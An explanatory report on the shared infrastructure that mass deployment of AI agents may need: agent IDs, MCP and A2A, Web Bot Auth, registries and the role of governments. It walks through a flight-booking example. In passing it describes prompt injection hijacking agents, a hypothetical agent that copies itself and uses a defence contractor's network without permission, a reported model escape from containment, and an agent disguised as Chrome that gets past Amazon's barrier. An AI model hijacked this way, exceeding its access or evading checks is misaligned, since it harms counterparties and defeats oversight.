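# The shared infrastructure that mass deployment of AI agents may require

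## What AI agents are and what shared infrastructure means

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as buying goods, booking a hotel or writing code, rather than only answering questions. Most current agents combine a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) with software that turns the model's output into actions such as web searches, payments and emails. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from conventional programs, which need exact instructions. An agent also deals with outside parties, such as a flight-booking site, and can work from a vague request. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the model generates the plan as it goes instead of following a fixed path, which makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict.

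The related phrase "agentic AI" usually means several coordinated agents that split up a goal and pursue it over a long period, according to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. In practice, AI agents and agentic AI are hard to distinguish, because one agent can start others. The makers of Kimi K2.5, for example, advertise that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single job.

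### The flight example

A traveller might tell an AI agent to find and buy a cheap flight to Lisbon in May for no more than $500. Her agent would contact a booking agency's agent, which would then contact an airline's agent that can sell the seat.

Parts of this already exist. Sabre, whose systems connect travel agencies with airlines, advertises flight shopping and booking for AI agents in a September 2026 press release, *MCP Is the New NDC* (NDC is the airline industry's format for sending out offers). On 12 November 2026 Travelport, a competitor, announced with Mastercard and two other partners that an AI agent had completed a real booking from search to ticket. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), this was a demonstration, not a public service, and the agent dealt with the existing booking systems of Travelport and the airline, not with an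 airline's agent. The chain of three agents therefore goes further than what was demonstrated.

That same week, United Airlines banned unauthorised third-party agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). To enforce such a ban, an airline needs to be able to tell agents from people, and authorised agents from unauthorised ones.

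### Model, agent, instance, operator, principal

People use "the AI" loosely for several different things, and in the flight example the differences matter.

| Term | Meaning | In the flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained system that produces text and decisions | A language model that an AI company hosts and rents out |
| Agent | A model plus its instructions, tools and memory | A travel assistant app |
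| Agent instance | One running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools, memory and history | The copy working on this Lisbon trip |
| Operator | The company that runs the agent and holds its keys | The maker of the travel assistant |
| Principal | The person or organisation for whom an agent acts | The traveller |
| Counterparty | The service, person or other agent with which an agent deals | For the traveller's agent, the agency's agent |

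All three agents might run on the same model and still be three agents with three operators. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that one agent can also run as thousands of copies at once. Chan and colleagues compare each copy, or instance, to a process on a computer, where the same program can be open several times and the operating system can close one window without affecting the others. They treat instances separately because two copies of an agent can have different users and behave differently, so a counterparty may have good reason to trust one and refuse the other.

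AI agents are hard to count when they can copy themselves. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent offers to speed up a user's slow home internet and the user taps "Yes". The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies, and together the agents end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is not obvious how many AI actors this example contains.

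The word "principal" comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Like a legal agent, an AI agent pursues someone else's goals. But *Law at the Speed of AI* stresses that nothing in the technical definition requires an AI agent to be a legal person. A wronged counterparty therefore has to look for a human or a company behind it.

Finding that human or company is difficult because nobody outside the operator can see both the account behind the agent and what the agent does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sets out what each party can observe. The company that hosts the model sees the text going in and out and the account used, but not the agent's subsequent actions. The airline sees those actions, but not the calls to the model or the account behind them.

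### What counts as agent infrastructure

Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and his co-authors proposed the term "agent infrastructure" in January 2025. They use it for technical systems and shared protocols that are external to agents and shape how agents interact with and affect the world. The definition excludes what an agent needs just to run, such as cloud computers and memory systems. It also excludes laws and regulators, although infrastructure can help apply laws.

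Infrastructure differs from "system-level" measures, which change the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. In road safety, driver training is a system-level measure, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras are infrastructure. Even good drivers need traffic lights, because they have to deal with strangers whose training they cannot inspect. Likewise, the airline has to deal with a traveller's agent whose training it cannot inspect.

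Chan and colleagues give agent infrastructure three functions.

**Attribution** ties actions and other facts to particular agents, users or companies. An agent could carry a link to a legal person, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. An intermediary could keep the person's name private and release it only when required, for instance for a court case. Certification would let anyone dealing with an agent check claims about it, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without asking. An agent ID would uniquely identify each instance of an agent and could have those claims attached.

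**Shaping interactions** covers the rules and connections through which agents deal with others. A service could open a separate channel for agents, then close it if malicious text began to spread between them, without cutting off human customers. An oversight layer would watch for questionable actions and let someone intervene, for instance by asking the traveller before her agent buys a non-refundable ticket. This category also includes protocols for agents to communicate with each other and ways to hold them to their promises, such as escrow, where a third party keeps the money until both sides have met their obligations.

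**Responding to harm** would involve incident reporting and rollbacks. Incident reporting would collect accounts of what went wrong, including from agents that observed it. Rollbacks would void or undo actions, such as a purchase made by a hijacked agent. Some actions can't be reversed, however, and easy rollbacks could create a moral hazard by giving developers and users less reason to prevent mistakes.

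The paper's case for this infrastructure rests largely on analogy, and it describes its list of proposals as incomplete. HTTPS, the protocol that secures web pages, made it safe to pay online and so helped online shopping grow into a market worth trillions of dollars. Infrastructure that makes agents accountable might remove a similar barrier. It might also spread good practice if counterparties refused to deal with agents that lacked certain safeguards, much as browsers warn users about insecure sites. Both arguments are plausible, but neither tests whether the infrastructure is needed. The traffic analogy is also weak at one point, because a road usually has an owner who can install traffic lights, while nobody owns the space between the traveller's agent and the airline's.

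Chan and colleagues' distinction about adoption is more useful for judging what mass deployment might bring about. Some infrastructure works only if other parties adopt it too. An agent ID is useless unless others recognise it, and a communication protocol needs both sides to use it. By contrast, an operator can add an oversight layer or a rollback tool alone and benefit immediately. Chan and colleagues also warn that infrastructure is only a platform for policies. For example, linking an agent to the traveller it acts for would not settle who bears the loss when it buys the wrong ticket.

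### Protocols, registries, standards and products

A protocol is an agreed format and order of messages that lets separately built systems work together. Two recur constantly in discussions of agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard way for AI agents to connect to tools and data, such as a calendar or a fare database. The tool's owner runs a server that lists what the tool can do. The agent sends the server a request naming the tool and receives the result.

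Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025, specifies how one agent hands work to another without seeing the other's tools, memory or plans. An agent that accepts work publishes a "card" listing its skills and address. Other agents can then send it a task and track the task's status until the result arrives.

An agent that receives a task through A2A will often call tools through MCP to finish it (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). In the flight example, the traveller's agent would check her calendar through MCP and contact the agency through A2A. The same industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, now hosts both protocols.

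A protocol is a set of rules, and a product is something a company or project builds to follow them. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project published its current rules on 28 July 2026, along with software kits that implement them in four programming languages. Developers download the project's main kits nearly half a billion times a month. The new rules removed the opening exchange in which the two sides identified themselves, so every request now carries its own protocol version and the identity of the client software. Developers have to rewrite products that relied on the old exchange.

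A registry is a maintained list that links names to facts such as owner, keys, address or status. A registry, such as the list of who keeps which car, needs an organisation to run it, correct it and decide who may look things up, whereas anyone can copy a rule such as the format of a number plate.

"Standard" is the most ambiguous of these words. Strictly, it means a specification that a recognised body has approved, or one so widely used that newcomers have little choice but to adopt it. Companies also apply the word to their own proposals. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* describes MCP as an open standard and likens it to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices. "Open" there means that anyone may read and use the rules, not that everyone has agreed on them. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists at least eight agent protocols and projects, and quotes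 an analyst who calls the situation a "land grab". Three of those listed share the initials ACP, and one of the three, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, had already merged into A2A in August 2025.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

Nearly every proposal for agent infrastructure relies on a few tools that already secure the web.

A **hash** is a short code that a public procedure computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common procedure, turns any input, whether a fare quote or a whole film, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so two parties can compare hashes to check that they hold identical copies of a document.

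A **digital signature** is a code that is made with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Suppose the agency's agent sends the offer "Lisbon, 14 May, $412".

1. In advance, the agency's software generates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public one.
2. The software computes the hash of the offer.
3. It combines the hash with the secret key to make the signature, and sends the offer and the signature together.
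4. The traveller's agent computes the hash of the offer it received. It then uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash.

The check fails if someone changes the price on the way. A successful check means that someone with the secret key signed exactly this offer, but that person may be a thief who copied the key. The signature alone also doesn't prove that the offer is honest or show when the agency made it.

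The traveller's agent also needs to know whose public key it has. For this, the web relies on **domain names**, which are readable addresses such as example.com. Companies register these names, and a worldwide directory translates them into the numbers that computers use. A **certificate** is a statement that a public key belongs to whoever controls a particular domain name. It is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust. A basic web certificate shows that the traveller's agent has reached the real example.com, but not whether example.com is a reliable travel agency.

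Certificates for agents could contain larger claims, but the reliability of those claims would depend heavily on the issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

An **access token** is a string of characters that lets a program use an account within set limits. When the traveller connects her calendar, she logs in to the calendar service and agrees to the request. The service then issues her agent a token that lets it read her appointments, perhaps for an hour, and the agent never sees her password. The usual protocol for this is OAuth. Anyone who holds a typical token can use it until it expires, but only with the service it was issued for, so an airline can't use the calendar token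 to find out whose agent has arrived.

### The questions the flight raises

Suppose the airline issues a non-refundable ticket for $480, and the traveller complains that she wanted a fare she could cancel. All three agents exchanged messages in the correct format.

- **Who is calling?** The airline's agent received a request from a piece of software. Was it the booking agency's agent, or an impostor using the agency's name?
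- **Who sent it?** Behind the agency there is supposed to be a traveller, with whom the airline has never dealt. Does she exist, and did she ask for this flight?
- **May it pay?** She set a limit of $500. Did her permission extend to a non-refundable fare, and could her agent pass that permission on to the agency's agent?
- **When did it happen?** The agency's records show that she cancelled after the purchase. Her own agent's records show that she cancelled before it.
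- **Who is at fault?** It could be the traveller, for a vague instruction, or the operator of any of the three agents, or the company that trained the model, or someone who planted misleading text on a page that one of the agents read.

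## Would mass deployment force shared infrastructure into existence?

Chan and colleagues' comparison with HTTPS suggests that agent infrastructure would be useful, but usefulness alone doesn't get anyone to build a thing. The stronger claim is that mass deployment would leave companies little choice, and it has four premises:

1. Agents increasingly deal with strangers, meaning services that have no earlier relationship with the agent's user or operator.
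2. Those services lose money when they can't tell one agent from another.
3. Separate agreements between every pair of companies don't scale.
4. Someone has both a reason to supply a shared system and the power to get others to use it.

All four hold to some degree, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks because a closed platform run by one company could meet many of the same needs.

### How often agents deal with strangers

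Most of the headline figures measure something other than agents. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Cloudflare's finding that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for more than 20% of the web. But a bot is any automated visitor, and many AI bots are crawlers, which copy pages in bulk and buy nothing. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, attributes 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to AI training.

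Shopping figures have a similar problem. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% from a year earlier. GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026) explains that Adobe counts visits from links in AI answers. The visitor is usually a person who asked a chatbot about a product and then clicked a link, rather than an AI agent.

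The closest thing to a count of agents is in HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). The company, which sells protection against bots, found that agent traffic grew 7,851% in 2025, but it started from almost nothing and by December was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Cloudflare (2025) reported that AI bots other than Google's made 4.2% of requests for web pages that year. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that agents made fewer than one in a thousand requests. This estimate is very rough because the two companies see different sites and both can miss agents that pass for people.

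Agents also browse far more than they buy. HUMAN Security found that 77% of agents' activity was on product and search pages and 2.3% was at checkout. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy on Black Friday 2026, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150.

Agents are much more common where programs connect directly to each other. The payments company Stripe reports that agents issue 70% of the commands for fetching data through its programming interface. But most of those agents work for developers who already have Stripe accounts, so they aren't strangers to Stripe. PitchBook, a financial data company, estimates that agents now do only about 1% of the $20 trillion of work they could plausibly do. Mass deployment among strangers has barely started, so today's patchy shared systems are weak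 evidence against the argument that it would force shared infrastructure into existence.

### What it costs to confuse agents

*Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Cloudflare's Galilee, Papper and Galloni, points out that an agent usually has a paying human behind it, so a shop that blocks the agent turns away a customer. But if the shop admits a thief's agent, it may have to absorb the loss from the fraud.

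Behaviour is a poor guide to whether an agent is legitimate. HUMAN Security notes that an agent that moves quickly through product pages and checks out could be a shopping assistant or a fraud operation. Its investigators also found that many requests labelled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots came from somewhere else, because attackers use those names to get past lists of allowed bots. Stricter filters risk blocking legitimate visitors, and Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7–15% of real traffic. HUMAN Security and Cloudflare both sell remedies, so their warnings deserve some skepticism. The mechanism they describe is still convincing, but the size of the losses is much less clear.

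Existing logins could solve much of this. The traveller in the flight example already gives her agent a token for her calendar. An airline could issue a similar token for her frequent-flyer account, and would then know whose agent it was dealing with, what the agent was allowed to do and how to revoke its access. That may be enough for regular customers of large companies.

It works less well when she has no account. Her agent might compare forty hotels, and opening an account with each would defeat the purpose. A login also doesn't distinguish her from her agent if the agent uses her browser session. Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity over this kind of ambiguity. According to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026), Amazon's core complaint is that Perplexity's Comet browser presents itself as ordinary Chrome even when an AI agent is in control. A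 token for the traveller's agent also gives the airline no information about the booking agency's agent, which is the one that contacts the airline.

Ordinary web pages also lack a standard way to state what an agent may do and how often, whereas programming interfaces usually have permissions and request limits. Marro and Torr (2025) worry in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that site owners will therefore ban agents altogether.

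One proposed remedy, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), starts from logins. Cloudflare announced it with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows a customer gives her agent a token, which the agent can show to other sites without revealing who she is. Existing logins reduce the need for new infrastructure, but they become shared infrastructure themselves once they have to work at sites that don't know the customer.

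### How many agreements?

If each of *n* companies needs an agreement with every other, the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. For 1,000 companies, that is 499,500. If they all use one registry instead, they need 1,000 registrations. For 10,000 companies, the totals are 49,995,000 agreements or 10,000 registrations.

The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions favor the registry. Most companies never deal with most others. If each of the 1,000 dealt with only twenty, they would need 10,000 agreements. If there were also ten rival registries and every company had to join them all, they would need 10,000 registrations, so using registries would no longer reduce the number of arrangements.

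The market is also lopsided. Five large agent operators and 995 services would need 4,975 agreements between them. Traffic from AI bots in general is already similarly concentrated. In 2025, OpenAI's bots produced about 69% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security observed, Meta's 16% and Anthropic's 11%. Most of that traffic was crawling, so agents may turn out to be less concentrated.

Publishers have signed more than 50 pairwise agreements with AI companies since 2023, and Weiss and colleagues describe licensing as still "largely bespoke". That pace is tolerable for a big newspaper group with lawyers, but it isn't much use to a local paper, or to a start-up whose agent needs to read a thousand local papers. The scaling argument therefore applies mostly to small and new companies, which also have the least power to bring about a shared system.

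### Can agents work it out themselves?

Marro and Torr, both at Oxford, argue that capable agents make much of the work of integrating software unnecessary. An agent can translate between two data formats, or click through a website built for people if it has no programming interface. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the best agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people.

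Agora, a system that Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, built and tested, goes further and lets agents invent formats as they need them:

1. Two agents that have never met begin in plain English.
2. If they expect to exchange many similar messages, their language models negotiate a "protocol document", a text that specifies what each message must contain.
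3. Each agent writes a small program that handles such messages, so that later exchanges don't need a language model, which is the expensive part.
4. Each later message carries the document's hash, so both sides know which format it follows. No central body has to hand out names or numbers for formats.
5. If a program fails, the agents go back to plain English.

In one demonstration, an agent for a London tour company agreed on a format with a weather agent. The tour agent would send a place and a date, and the weather agent would return the temperature, rainfall and general conditions. Negotiating and programming the format cost $0.043, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average, so the format paid for itself by the third use.

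The researchers then connected 100 agents running on three language models and gave them 1,000 requests. When one agent ordered food, the restaurant's agent requested a driver from a delivery agent, which checked the traffic with another agent. None of them had information about the whole chain. The run cost $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only English.

This is good evidence that nobody needs to standardise every format in advance, but much weaker evidence that agents can do without shared infrastructure. Agora's agents still relied on HTTPS and a common wrapper for their messages. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, therefore calls Agora a "meta-protocol" with a minimal message contract. The researchers also supplied the agents' addresses and connected them by hand, so the agents did not have to find suitable partners themselves.

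More importantly, the demonstrations didn't include impostors. A fraudulent weather agent could agree on a format and on what "temperature" means as fluently as a real one, so negotiation alone can't prove an agent's identity. Marro and Torr seem to accept this, since they call for agent IDs, authenticated delegation and signed permission documents.

Agents that can use human websites may even strengthen the case for identifying agents. Bots used to be clumsy, which gave site owners some protection. As that protection fades, site owners turn to countermeasures such as Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which leads suspected crawlers through decoy pages. Honest operators then have a reason to want a way to show that they aren't the target.

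### Open systems or closed platforms

Cloudflare, for example, has both the motive and the power to supply shared infrastructure. It makes money by controlling access to websites, and in 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains. If such a company checks visitors for a particular kind of signature, agent operators have a strong reason to provide one.

The same kind of power could produce closed systems. Galilee and colleagues describe a possible future in which a handful of companies control discovery, identity and payments, and everyone else has to go through them. Cloudflare offers open standards as the alternative and sells services that use them, so its warning is self-interested, but some evidence already supports it. Meta's Muse placed 53% of AI agent orders in data from Forter, a fraud-prevention company, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's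 Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). An operator with that share could verify its own users, hold their cards and keep all the records. A merchant would then need a relationship with the operator but no shared registry. However, there are so few agent orders in total that the shares could change quickly.

Marro and Torr worry that agents will free users from closed websites only to lock them into an agent provider. Srinivasan, a lawyer, argues that sites unable to distinguish good-faith agents from bad ones will rationally put their content behind logins and paywalls. She also warns that a few identity providers could form a cartel.

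The forcing argument therefore supports the prediction that somebody will probably identify agents and handle their payments, because trade between strangers is hard otherwise. It gives much less reason to expect that this infrastructure will be open, or that agents from different companies will be able to use it on equal terms.

### Demand, incidents and law

Commercial demand is strongest where a missing system prevents a sale. Rudy Yang, an analyst at PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that agents can't fully join the online economy because payments and liability remain unsolved. Companies that earn a fee on each purchase have an obvious reason to work on payments, but much less reason to fund systems that mainly protect outsiders.

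Incidents can create demand among customers who didn't previously care. After an incident like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its containment, companies and officials may be persuaded to pay for monitoring they had put off. But nobody controls when incidents happen, and a system designed in response to one may be less suited to later failures.

Existing law can give sites a reason to install identity checks even where the commercial benefit is modest. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court interpreted the main federal computer-fraud law as making liability depend on whether a gate was up or down. Srinivasan reads this to mean that liability requires bypassing a technical barrier, not just breaking a written policy. Sites have long used a file called robots.txt to state which bots may visit, but compliance is voluntary. A site that requires a signed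 credential has a much stronger claim to have a gate, and an operator that forges the credential or bypasses the check also leaves evidence. She presents this as a plausible argument rather than settled law, and it concerns only the United States.

### What governments would have to supply

Chan is the sole author of *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, which considers who will build agent infrastructure. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the analysis among that year's outputs, and the analysis mentions Google's agent protocol, so he published it in April 2025 or later that year.

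Chan expects private companies to supply tools that help users control their agents, because people prefer agents they can control. These tools include limited permissions that a user can withdraw, previews of an agent's actions, undo functions and monitoring. But profit and users' interests don't always align, so a company might set default spending limits too high or make the undo function hard to find. Chan notes that regulation made it easier for credit card users to dispute fraudulent charges, and similar regulation may be necessary for agents.

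Chan is also optimistic about systems that help agents deal with websites and other agents, such as lists of approved agents, communication protocols, reputation systems and ways to make binding commitments. Agents are more useful if websites admit them, and websites benefit if they can admit customers' agents without being flooded with spam. He suggests a role in the shared protocols for the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, which already set standards for the internet and the web.

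Companies have weaker reasons to protect against systemic risks, because few customers choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. In Chan's example, several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock, and an attacker hijacks all of these agents by planting a prompt injection (text that changes what an agent does) on a supplier's website. Companies could pool anonymised data to spot such failures early, but competitors may not want to share it. Emergency "circuit breakers" that restrict agents' activity face a similar problem. Concern for the industry's reputation might motivate some cooperation, and AI companies already have one agreement to share information, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

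Chan then asks whether private infrastructure would be secure, neutral between agents and interoperable. He expects it to be reasonably secure, partly because private companies promoted HTTPS and large technology firms have reputations to protect. He saw no evidence yet of problems with neutrality or interoperability, but he did see incentives for companies to favour some agents and lock users in.

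He thinks only one gap clearly requires government action. If agents are to present official IDs, governments must let others check them, for instance by publishing a public key. For the other gaps, he recommends watching for problems. Consumer agencies could test agents, and cybersecurity agencies could help organisations find weaknesses. If the private sector fails to provide the infrastructure, governments could convene companies, regulate them or set up public institutions. He concedes that companies may not respond sensibly to incentives, that governments may lack the skill to build such systems, and that users may fear surveillance. He leaves aside places with little digital access.

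Events since then mostly support him on interaction protocols. Rival companies announced PACT together, and OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard have adopted signed requests for agent traffic, according to Srinivasan. Shared defences against systemic risk have developed more slowly, as he predicted, and most monitoring of agents still happens inside individual companies.

His finding of no evidence on neutrality has held up less well. Amazon is suing over Perplexity's agent while offering its own web agent, Nova Act. Its security complaint may be sound, but it also has a commercial reason to exclude a competitor. Weiss and colleagues object that Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so sites can't easily refuse the AI use without also losing search visitors from Google, which supplies about 88% of referral traffic. Neither case proves that governments must intervene, but both are the kind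 of evidence Chan wanted them to look for.

Governments are also starting to deal with agents directly. GovAI's *Alan Chan* page lists a later paper on agents flooding government services. When agents make applying easy, public offices have to manage the surge in applications without shutting out people who need help. The 2025 analysis doesn't discuss this need, and an office facing it can't simply wait for the market to meet it.

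Provenance, timestamps and shared records are harder to forecast, because they matter mainly after something has gone wrong. The ratings below are judgements, and "unaided" means without government action or a major incident.

| Infrastructure | Main force behind it | Likely to appear unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| User controls, such as spending limits and undo | Commercial demand | Very likely, though defaults may favour the seller |
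| Communication protocols | Commercial demand | Very likely; agents can negotiate some formats themselves |
| Identification of an agent's operator | Commercial demand and computer-fraud law | Likely, but a few companies may control it |
| Payment permissions | Commercial demand and liability | Likely |
| Shared registries and reputation systems | Commercial demand | Uncertain; large platforms may keep their own |
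| Provenance and independent timestamps | Liability | Uncertain; most useful in disputes |
| Checks on official IDs | Law and commercial demand | No; governments must give access |
| Accountability records across companies | Incidents and liability | Unlikely, though each company will keep its own logs |
| Monitoring and emergency limits across companies | Incidents | Unlikely |

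## Agent identity and what exactly is identified

When the airline in the flight example asks who is calling, an answer such as "agent 4471" helps only if both sides agree on what the number refers to. It could refer to the language model, the travel app, the copy of the app working on the Lisbon trip, the company that runs it or the traveller. Internet engineers have been imprecise about this for years. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a recent Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) session on the names that programs use when they request OAuth tokens, and notes that people haven't always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

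### What an ID might name

| The ID names | What a counterparty could do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Refuse a model with a known weakness | Who is using it, since unrelated apps can share a model |
| The software | Insist on a version that has a security fix | Which copy is calling, and for whom |
| The instance | Stop one hijacked copy without blocking the rest | Who answers for it |
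| The operator | Complain to the company, block it or sue it | Which user sent the agent |
| The user | Apply her account rights, or send her the bill | Which software acted, and whether she allowed it |

Which of these a service needs depends on its purpose. An airline that wants to give agents plain fare data instead of a page full of pictures only has to know that the visitor is software. To recover its money after a fraudulent booking, it has to identify a person or company. Flanagan adds that knowing which software is calling helps a service very little in deciding whether to allow the request. An agent can also prove that it has permission without naming the person who granted it, so some problems described as identity problems are really problems of delegated authority.

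### Binding, certification and the agent ID

Chan and colleagues define **identity binding** as authenticating an identity, for example by checking the traveller's passport, and then linking that identity to an agent, an instance or an action. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. A thief's agent may be correctly linked to a stolen account, or a genuine passport may be linked to the wrong agent.

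An agent can be bound to the identity of someone other than its user. A counterparty might care more about the company whose employee uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work or an insurer that has agreed to cover some of the losses. Binding doesn't make any of them responsible for everything the agent does, but it lets a wronged counterparty know whom to approach first. It could also be evidence that an agent entered a contract on behalf of a particular principal.

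**Certification** covers claims about the agent itself, such as what data it collects, and the certifier can later withdraw a certificate. An **agent ID** groups one instance's bindings and certificates. The ID of the traveller's agent might contain an instance number, the operator's name, a statement from an identity-checking firm that a real adult is responsible for the agent, and a certificate that the agent asks before spending money. The airline would check each item separately, because a reliable identity check doesn't make the spending certificate reliable.

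Banks' customer checks and ordinary logins already provide parts of this. But many accounts can be traced only to a pseudonym, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents dealing with other agents, or for insurers and overseers.

### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Most bots identify themselves with a User-Agent string, a line of text in each web request that names the browser or bot, but anyone can put any name there. Meunier (2025) describes the problems with two alternatives in *Web bot auth Glossary*, a draft written for the IETF. A site can keep a list of the internet addresses an operator uses, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, so it is often unclear who is using an address. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner. An operator could instead agree on a secret with each site, but this becomes impractical beyond a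 few partners.

Web Bot Auth uses a digital signature instead:

1. The operator publishes its public key, usually at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs parts of the request. These include the site's domain name and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a label that identifies the key and, usually, the domain where the site can find it.
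4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier. A company that filters traffic for the site can do this instead.
5. The site checks the signature. If it matches and is still in date, the site applies its own rules and decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or refuse it.

The domain name and expiry time prevent simple reuse of a signed request. A dishonest hotel site that receives one can't pose as the traveller's agent by forwarding it to the airline, because the signature is for the hotel's domain.

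A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's secret key recently signed a request to the airline's site. Unless someone has stolen the key, this tells the airline which operator's agent is calling. The airline doesn't learn who the agent is acting for, what permission it has, or which model or instance is behind the request. The basic design also doesn't require the signature to cover the order, so the signature may be poor evidence of what the agent asked to buy.

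A signed request also doesn't show that the operator is honest. Srinivasan compares it to a police badge that anyone can look up, rather than a person in a costume claiming to be a police officer. The comparison is fair when the site already knows the operator, but only the police issue police badges, whereas anyone can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. Meunier accepts that a site may have to take an unknown key on first sight, with a low level of trust. To trust it more, the site needs a registry or a record of the operator's past behaviour.

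Web Bot Auth identifies operators. The DNSid proposal would go further and tie each agent to an existing domain name, according to *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal comes from a company that runs domain-name registries.

### How workload identity differs

Large companies already identify software inside their own systems. Engineers call a running program with a particular job a workload. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each workload a name that looks like a web address. Before a program receives a certificate for its name, the system checks details such as which machine it runs on and which system account started it. The certificate expires quickly, often within an hour, and the program never needs a stored password. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is working on how to carry such identities across separate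 systems.

This can be more precise than Web Bot Auth. The maker of the travel assistant can use it to distinguish its booking program from its email program, and let only the booking program reach the payment system. But the airline has no particular reason to trust the names another company gives its programs. Even inside the company, a SPIFFE name normally belongs to a service, and many running copies of that service can share it. The two systems work together fairly well. Workload identity can control which programs may use the operator's signing key, and Web Bot Auth presents the resulting signature to outside parties.

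### Short-lived, copied and changing agents

The traveller's agent might start a sub-agent that runs for ten seconds, just long enough to check one hotel's price and report back. If a registry had to approve each new agent, the approval might take longer than the job. The operator can instead sign the sub-agent's request with its usual key, so that the hotel sees only the operator. That is enough for a price check. If the sub-agent books a room, the hotel has more reason to want an ID that links it to the agent that started it. The ID of such a short-lived agent is mostly useful as a record of that link, which somebody has to keep because a complaint may arrive weeks after the sub-agent is gone.

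A copied instance is harder to identify, because it starts with the same history, tools and memory as the original. If it also has the same key, no signature can distinguish them. Suppose the operator restores the traveller's agent from a backup after a system crash, but the original is still running. Both copies have it in memory that she wants a flight to Lisbon and has $500 to spend, and both may buy one. The two purchases would appear to the airline to come from the same agent.

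The operator can avoid this by giving every instance a fresh key when it starts and keeping keys out of backups, but the airline can't check that the operator does so. Instance IDs also work poorly for limiting how much each agent may do, because an operator can get around the limit by starting more instances. Limits on an operator or a verified user are harder to escape.

If the operator swaps the agent's model, the agent keeps the same name, key, user and memory, and its signatures still pass, but it may behave quite differently. I think it is more useful to consider each use of the ID separately than to argue about whether this is still "the same agent". The traveller's reservation should survive the swap, just as a company's contracts survive when it replaces its staff. A certificate based on tests of the old model should not, because those tests are no longer evidence about how the agent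 behaves. A certificate should therefore name the model version it covers and lapse when the version changes. The operator would still have to report the change, and an operator that rents its model may not notice every update by the company that hosts it.

All of these cases depend on the operator's cooperation. If an operator doesn't sign its agent's requests, they look ordinary to the site. A missing signature doesn't prove that a request came from an agent, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either.

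### Must an agent announce itself? Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal dispute about this is Amazon's suit over Perplexity's Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can shop for its user. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Chrome and to identify its agents openly. Amazon sued a few days later under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that it had put up a technical barrier against the assistant and that Perplexity bypassed it within 24 hours by releasing an update.

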